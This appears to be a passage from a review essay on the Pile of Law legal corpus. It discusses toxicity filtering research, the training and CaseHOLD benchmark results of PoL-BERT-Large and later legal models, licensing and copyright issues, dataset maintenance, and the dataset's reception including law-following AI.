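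Training a filter on the courts' standard for offensive language would also be harder. When a court protects an applicant's name, the initials show where it did so, but nothing in the text shows where a lawyer refrained from using a slur. And if slurs in modern opinions are almost all mentions, a classifier would have few uses to compare them with. Researchers could take uses from old opinions or web forums, but a classifier might then learn to recognize the period or writing style instead of the difference between use and mention.

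Henderson and colleagues give another reason developers might need to filter more strictly than courts do. Models such as RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, process text in windows of at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments). If an offensive quotation fills most of a window, the model trains on it as though someone were using the words directly. Henderson and colleagues expected the courts' standard to become more reasonable as windows grew.

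Longer windows help because a quotation is more likely to share a window with the text that introduces it. *IF-GUIDE*, for example, trains on 2,048 tokens at a time. But a model trained to predict the next word uses only the text before it. If a judge quotes a racist statute and condemns it a page later, the condemnation can't affect how the model learns to predict the statute's words. A masked language model like PoL-BERT-Large avoids this problem if the condemnation fits in the window.

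### Toxicity filtering since 2022

Lucia Zheng and Dan Jurafsky, who co-wrote the Pile of Law paper, later helped test whether models can distinguish using hateful words from mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) examines hateful statements and replies that repeat some of the hateful words to challenge them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. A ToxiGen classifier flagged 24% of the replies and missed 78% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better, flagging 9% of the replies and missing 20% of the hateful statements, and prompts that explained the distinction reduced language models' errors. This suggests that describing the courts' standard to a capable model could be a more direct way to apply it than having a model learn it from opinions.

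Filters still disagree, including on ordinary web text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Agreement between the guardrails (kappa) ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. In a set of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so that figure isn't an error rate for typical web pages. The annotators' own kappa was only 0.46, so some of the disagreement comes from the concept of toxicity and not from the software.

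A separate question is whether removing toxic text is a good idea at all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering, the most effective, shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on one of their two sets of prompts:

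| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Li and colleagues think that training on more toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so correcting it interferes less with everything else. Weak steering reduced general ability only slightly, but strong steering reduced it considerably, and more in the 4chan model than in the clean one. The benefit under steering also shrank when 4chan text exceeded 10%.

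These results come from a model with a billion parameters, and Perspective, which has the faults described above, scored its outputs. They are also weak evidence about court opinions, because most slurs in opinions are quotations, unlike most slurs on 4chan. Still, they give some reason to doubt that more filtering is always safer.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) provides evidence for filtering. Removing the toxic or hateful sentences from a small training corpus, 3.39% of the total, significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who also found that toxic text makes a model worse before correction. A developer who releases an uncorrected model therefore has more reason to filter than one who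 plans to steer it or train it further.

Filtering seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than attitudes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked that knowledge and were hard to teach it afterwards, while other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text gave no such lasting protection. One proposed explanation is that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

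Developers also have alternatives to deleting documents. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to rewrite toxic training text in milder words. Rewriting could suit forum posts, but it would falsify a court's account of the evidence or of a statute. Filtering individual tokens seems a better fit for legal text, because a developer could drop a slur and keep the rest of the opinion. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that token filtering removed an unwanted ability with less harm to other abilities than deleting whole documents, but the ability they removed was medical knowledge, not the use of offensive language.

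## Legal language models built on the dataset, and its reception

Henderson and colleagues wanted the Pile of Law to help researchers train language models for legal work, as well as learn data filters. The paper covers their own model, PoL-BERT-Large, only in a short appendix, but later researchers seem to have used the dataset mostly to train models.

### Training PoL-BERT-Large

Henderson and colleagues trained the model from scratch, starting with random weights. It is the same size as BERT-large, the larger of Google's original BERT models. They trained it on about 30 GB of text, or 12% of the dataset, sampled evenly across the sources. They included all the text from small sources but only a fraction from large ones. If the same cap applied to every source, it would have been roughly 2.5 GB, and CourtListener's opinions would have made up about 8% of the sample, compared with 31% of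 the full dataset.

The team built a vocabulary of 29,000 words and word fragments from the text, then added randomly chosen terms from Black's Law Dictionary to bring it to 32,000. They made 20 copies of each passage, each with different words hidden.

Training was harder than the researchers expected. When they shuffled the data randomly, no run reached a reasonable result. They then arranged the sources so that every chip processed the same mixture, but large batches and high learning rates still made training unstable. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. They settled on batches of 128 passages and a learning rate of 0.000005, which made training stable but slow. They stopped after about two weeks and 1.7 million steps, and they think the model may be undertrained.

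The tiny learning rate, which meant the model learned little from each step, seems a better explanation than a shortage of text. At up to 512 tokens per passage, 1.7 million steps come to as many as 111 billion tokens, more than ten times what a 30 GB sample is likely to hold. The authors report that they didn't complete a full pass over the data, but they were presumably counting all 20 copies of each passage.

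### The CaseHOLD test

When judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short statement of its holding, the legal rule that the court applied. In CaseHOLD, that statement is hidden and a model has to pick it out of five candidates. The dataset has about 53,000 questions, including about 3,900 in the test set. Each question has one right answer, so the F1 score is practically the same as the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score about 20.

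Henderson and colleagues compared their model with general BERT-large and with CaseLaw-BERT, a model about a third of the size that Lucia Zheng and colleagues had trained in 2021. *LexGLUE* (2021), which introduced a set of seven legal tests including a version of CaseHOLD, describes CaseLaw-BERT as trained from scratch on 3.4 million US court decisions. "Tuned" in the table means that the Pile of Law team tried several settings when adapting the model to the test:

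| Model | Pretraining text | CaseHOLD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw-BERT, tuned | US court decisions | 78.5 |
| CaseLaw-BERT, as reported in LexGLUE | US court decisions | 75.4 |
| PoL-BERT-Large, tuned | Sample of the Pile of Law | 75.0 |
| BERT-large, tuned | General English | 71.3 |

Legal text clearly helped. With this many test questions, chance in which ones were included would rarely produce a gap of more than two points, and PoL-BERT-Large beat BERT-large by 3.7. But the smaller CaseLaw-BERT beat PoL-BERT-Large by almost as much.

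The paper's main text describes its own model's results more favorably, as "comparable" to those of smaller, more specialized models. That holds only if a tuned PoL-BERT-Large is compared with an untuned CaseLaw-BERT. Tuning alone raised CaseLaw-BERT's score by 3.1 points, so the two models should be compared on their tuned scores.

CaseLaw-BERT's training text fits the CaseHOLD test very closely because both come from the Harvard Law Library's case law corpus, as Lee (2023) explains in *LexGPT 0.1*. The training text amounted to 37 GB, perhaps fifteen times as much opinion text as PoL-BERT-Large's sample contained. The result therefore suggests that close fit matters more than breadth for this test.

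The CaseHOLD result is weak evidence about whether broader training data helps on other legal tasks. CaseHOLD contains no contracts or statutes, and the two models also differ in vocabulary, size and training settings. A fair comparison would involve training one model on court opinions and another on the mixture, with the same settings and amount of text, and then testing both on several areas of law.

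In a broader independent comparison in 2023, researchers gave seven models one round of training on each of six legal tasks. RoBERTa-large, a general model, beat PoL-BERT-Large on five of them and was also better at filling in hidden legal terms in US court opinions. The researchers suspected that the Pile of Law was too American and lacked diversity, but that doesn't explain a poor result on American terms. They also listed PoL-BERT-Large as trained on all 256 GB, when it had used only a sample. A likelier reason for the gap seems to be that RoBERTa-large had processed about 2 trillion tokens, roughly 18 times as many as PoL-BERT-Large.

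### Later models and corpora

The researchers who made that comparison reused two small parts of the Pile of Law, the US state codes and the Canadian court decisions, in their own legal corpus. *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by Daniel Ho of the Pile of Law team, included the whole dataset unaltered. The Pile of Law had grown to 292 GB by January 2023, and that version makes up 42% of MultiLegalPile's 689 GB of legal text in 24 languages.

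Niklaus and colleagues started from XLM-R, a multilingual model already trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text, and continued its training on legal text with a peak learning rate 20 times that of PoL-BERT-Large. Their large English model scored 77.0 on CaseHOLD and 72.7 across LexGLUE's seven tests, compared with 74.4 and 70.9 for RoBERTa-large. It was slightly worse than RoBERTa-large at classifying contract clauses, which they attributed to a shortage of contracts in their corpus. The Pile of Law probably supplied most of the model's English training text, but the experiment can't separate its contribution from that of the other sources.

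Lee used the first release to train text-generating models from scratch. He reasoned that a model trained on general text might produce non-legal text, which lawyers would have little use for. The models follow the design of GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, and have between 456 million and 6 billion parameters. He trained them on about a tenth of the dataset's 60 billion tokens.

On CaseHOLD, the 456-million-parameter model got 49.6% of the questions right and a 1.6-billion-parameter model only 27.6%. Lee wanted lawyers to be able to adapt the models without writing code, so he had the models generate each answer's label as text, whereas the BERT models had an extra layer for choosing between answers. The restriction to generating text and the short training seem more likely causes of the low scores than the dataset.

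*LawInstruct* (2024) used the dataset indirectly, by continuing to train Google's T5 models on MultiLegalPile. The largest models were unstable until the researchers cut the batch size from 1,024 to 128, the same size Henderson and colleagues had ended up using. This could be a coincidence, since very large models can be unstable on any data.

Other projects cite the paper without clearly using the data. *SaulLM-7B* (2024), on a legal model with seven billion parameters, cites it for the point that law varies between jurisdictions. The model's developers took court opinions from The Pile and used only the part of MultiLegalPile licensed for commercial use, which presumably excludes the Pile of Law, whose licence forbids such use. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, also cites the paper.

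Better evidence on how to train such models comes from Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, which Henderson co-wrote. It uses different data, 8.3 million US court opinions from a collection called COLD. The starting point was ModernBERT, a newer model in the BERT style that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. Further training on the opinions raised the large version's CaseHOLD score from 76.9 to 78.6, whereas a model of the same design trained on them from scratch reached only 75.0. (Training from scratch did better on some search tasks, at least for the smaller models.)

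The table lists these results with the earlier ones. The projects adapted their models to the test in different ways, so small differences between their results don't mean much.

| Model | Starting point | Legal training text | CaseHOLD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammbach's large model | ModernBERT | US court opinions | 78.6 |
| CaseLaw-BERT, tuned | Random weights | US court decisions | 78.5 |
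| Niklaus and colleagues' large English model | XLM-R | English part of MultiLegalPile | 77.0 |
| Stammbach's large model from scratch | Random weights | US court opinions | 75.0 |
| PoL-BERT-Large, tuned | Random weights | 30 GB sample of the Pile of Law | 75.0 |
| Lee's 456-million-parameter model | Random weights | About a tenth of the Pile of Law | 49.6 |

Training from scratch may partly explain PoL-BERT-Large's trouble, but it can't fully explain it, because CaseLaw-BERT was also trained from scratch. Stammbach adds that training from scratch might work better with more legal text, such as the whole Pile of Law. So the 2022 experiment apparently has yet to be run at full scale.

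In the same work, the model became worse at filling in terms used by the European Court of Human Rights after the extra training on US opinions, which is one reason to train on a broader range of legal text.

### Licences and copyright

The main text of the Pile of Law paper describes all the material as openly licensed, but the appendix lists the licence as unknown for the EDGAR contracts, credit card agreements, terms of service and bar exam outlines. For these, Henderson and colleagues rely largely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The EDGAR contracts, at about 14 GB or 6% of the dataset, make up nearly all of this text.

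Some other sources restrict commercial use: the European human rights decisions, the world constitutions, the European Parliament debates, the US Tax Court collection and some of the casebooks. They total about 1.6 GB, or 0.6% of the dataset. Yet the authors placed the entire dataset under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, explaining that the licences of some sources might bind them. This Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to carry the same terms.

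Companies therefore face a restriction on the whole compilation that seems to stem from less than 1% of the text. They can still get public-domain opinions from CourtListener, but they then have to redo part of the work of assembling the dataset. The portion copied into MultiLegalPile keeps the same licence, so the restriction applies there too.

A licence that forbids commercial use isn't open in the usual sense of letting anyone use the work for any purpose. The Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus from 2025, follows this stricter standard, so it could have included the public-domain opinions but not the non-commercial sources.

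Court filings are a larger problem because they account for about 70 GB, more than a quarter of the dataset. The appendix lists them as public domain, which is right for a federal judge's order. But private lawyers write most of the briefs, and an exhibit can be almost anything. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix*, a copyright lawsuit, the exhibits included entire books.

Henderson and colleagues think fair use protects the release of such exhibits as part of court proceedings. A model that generated competing books might still infringe copyright, and some countries have no fair use doctrine. In those situations they advise leaving out the filings. That would also remove most of the argumentative writing, which they had added the filings to provide.

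Niklaus and colleagues assumed that fair use would cover training legal models, but noted in 2023 that copyright questions about generative AI remained unresolved.

*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a way to use risky text without training on it. The model is trained only on permissively licensed text, and the rest goes in a separate datastore from which the model retrieves text as it generates. If a copyright owner objects, the developer can delete the work from the datastore without retraining. Without the datastore, the model was competitive on the kinds of text its training covered and worse on others, but adding the datastore closed much of that gap. For the Pile of Law, a developer could train on the opinions and put the filings in the datastore.

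### Upkeep

Henderson and colleagues began uploading the data in February 2022 to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. On their page at Stanford's RegLab, they describe the dataset as growing, and it did grow during the first year. But as of May 2024, they had not changed its loading script since 8 January 2023, and users' threads on Hugging Face included a request for the licences of the individual parts, a report of a data issue and the question "How do you use this?"

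The Pile of Law will probably fail to load in current versions of Hugging Face's software library because it uses a loading script, a small program that tells the library how to fetch and read a dataset's files. Oumi, which provides software for training models, warns that versions 4.0.0 and later don't support these scripts, and has deprecated its own code for loading The Pile, which has the same kind of script. Oumi recommends installing an older version of the library to load The Pile, and this should work for the Pile of Law too. The online viewer is also switched off on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pile of Law*, which makes it harder to inspect the text before downloading it.

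### Reception

Surveys of legal language technology have mostly repeated the paper's own account. *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024) calls the Pile of Law the first large-scale legal text collection and credits it with practical lessons for filtering. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023) correctly reports that PoL-BERT-Large didn't outperform the model trained only on case law, but wrongly describes the dataset as filtered in a way that stops a model from learning toxic or private content. The dataset's creators left nearly all the text as courts and agencies had published it, including slurs and litigants' names.

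Within two weeks of the release, Cullen O'Keefe's *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI* (2022) considered what the experiments meant for his proposal to build AI systems that learn legal rules and keep AI agents' actions within the law. O'Keefe had expected training on legal text to make language models behave better by legal standards, and to produce models that could help other AI systems comply with the law. He took the immigration and Jane Doe experiments as evidence for the first expectation. For the second, he pointed to the Pile of Law paper's suggestion that developers use such models to filter data.

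I think the immigration experiment fits the second expectation better. The researchers trained its classifier on paragraphs they had labeled, so it is a tool for checking text rather than a model whose own behaviour improved from reading a lot of law. Only the Jane Doe experiment tested what legal pretraining does by itself, and its result was ambiguous.

O'Keefe called the evidence "a very weak form of legal rule-learning" and did not present it as a major vindication of his idea. A full law-following system would need far more data about facts and law, and it would have to analyse the legal consequences of an agent's actions explicitly. The Pile of Law models had only picked up statistical tendencies in text. Engineers would also have to build the system into an agent so that it constrained the agent's actions, which he expected to take considerable work. Still, the results made him more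 optimistic that legal text could be useful for AI safety, an idea that until then had been mainly theoretical.
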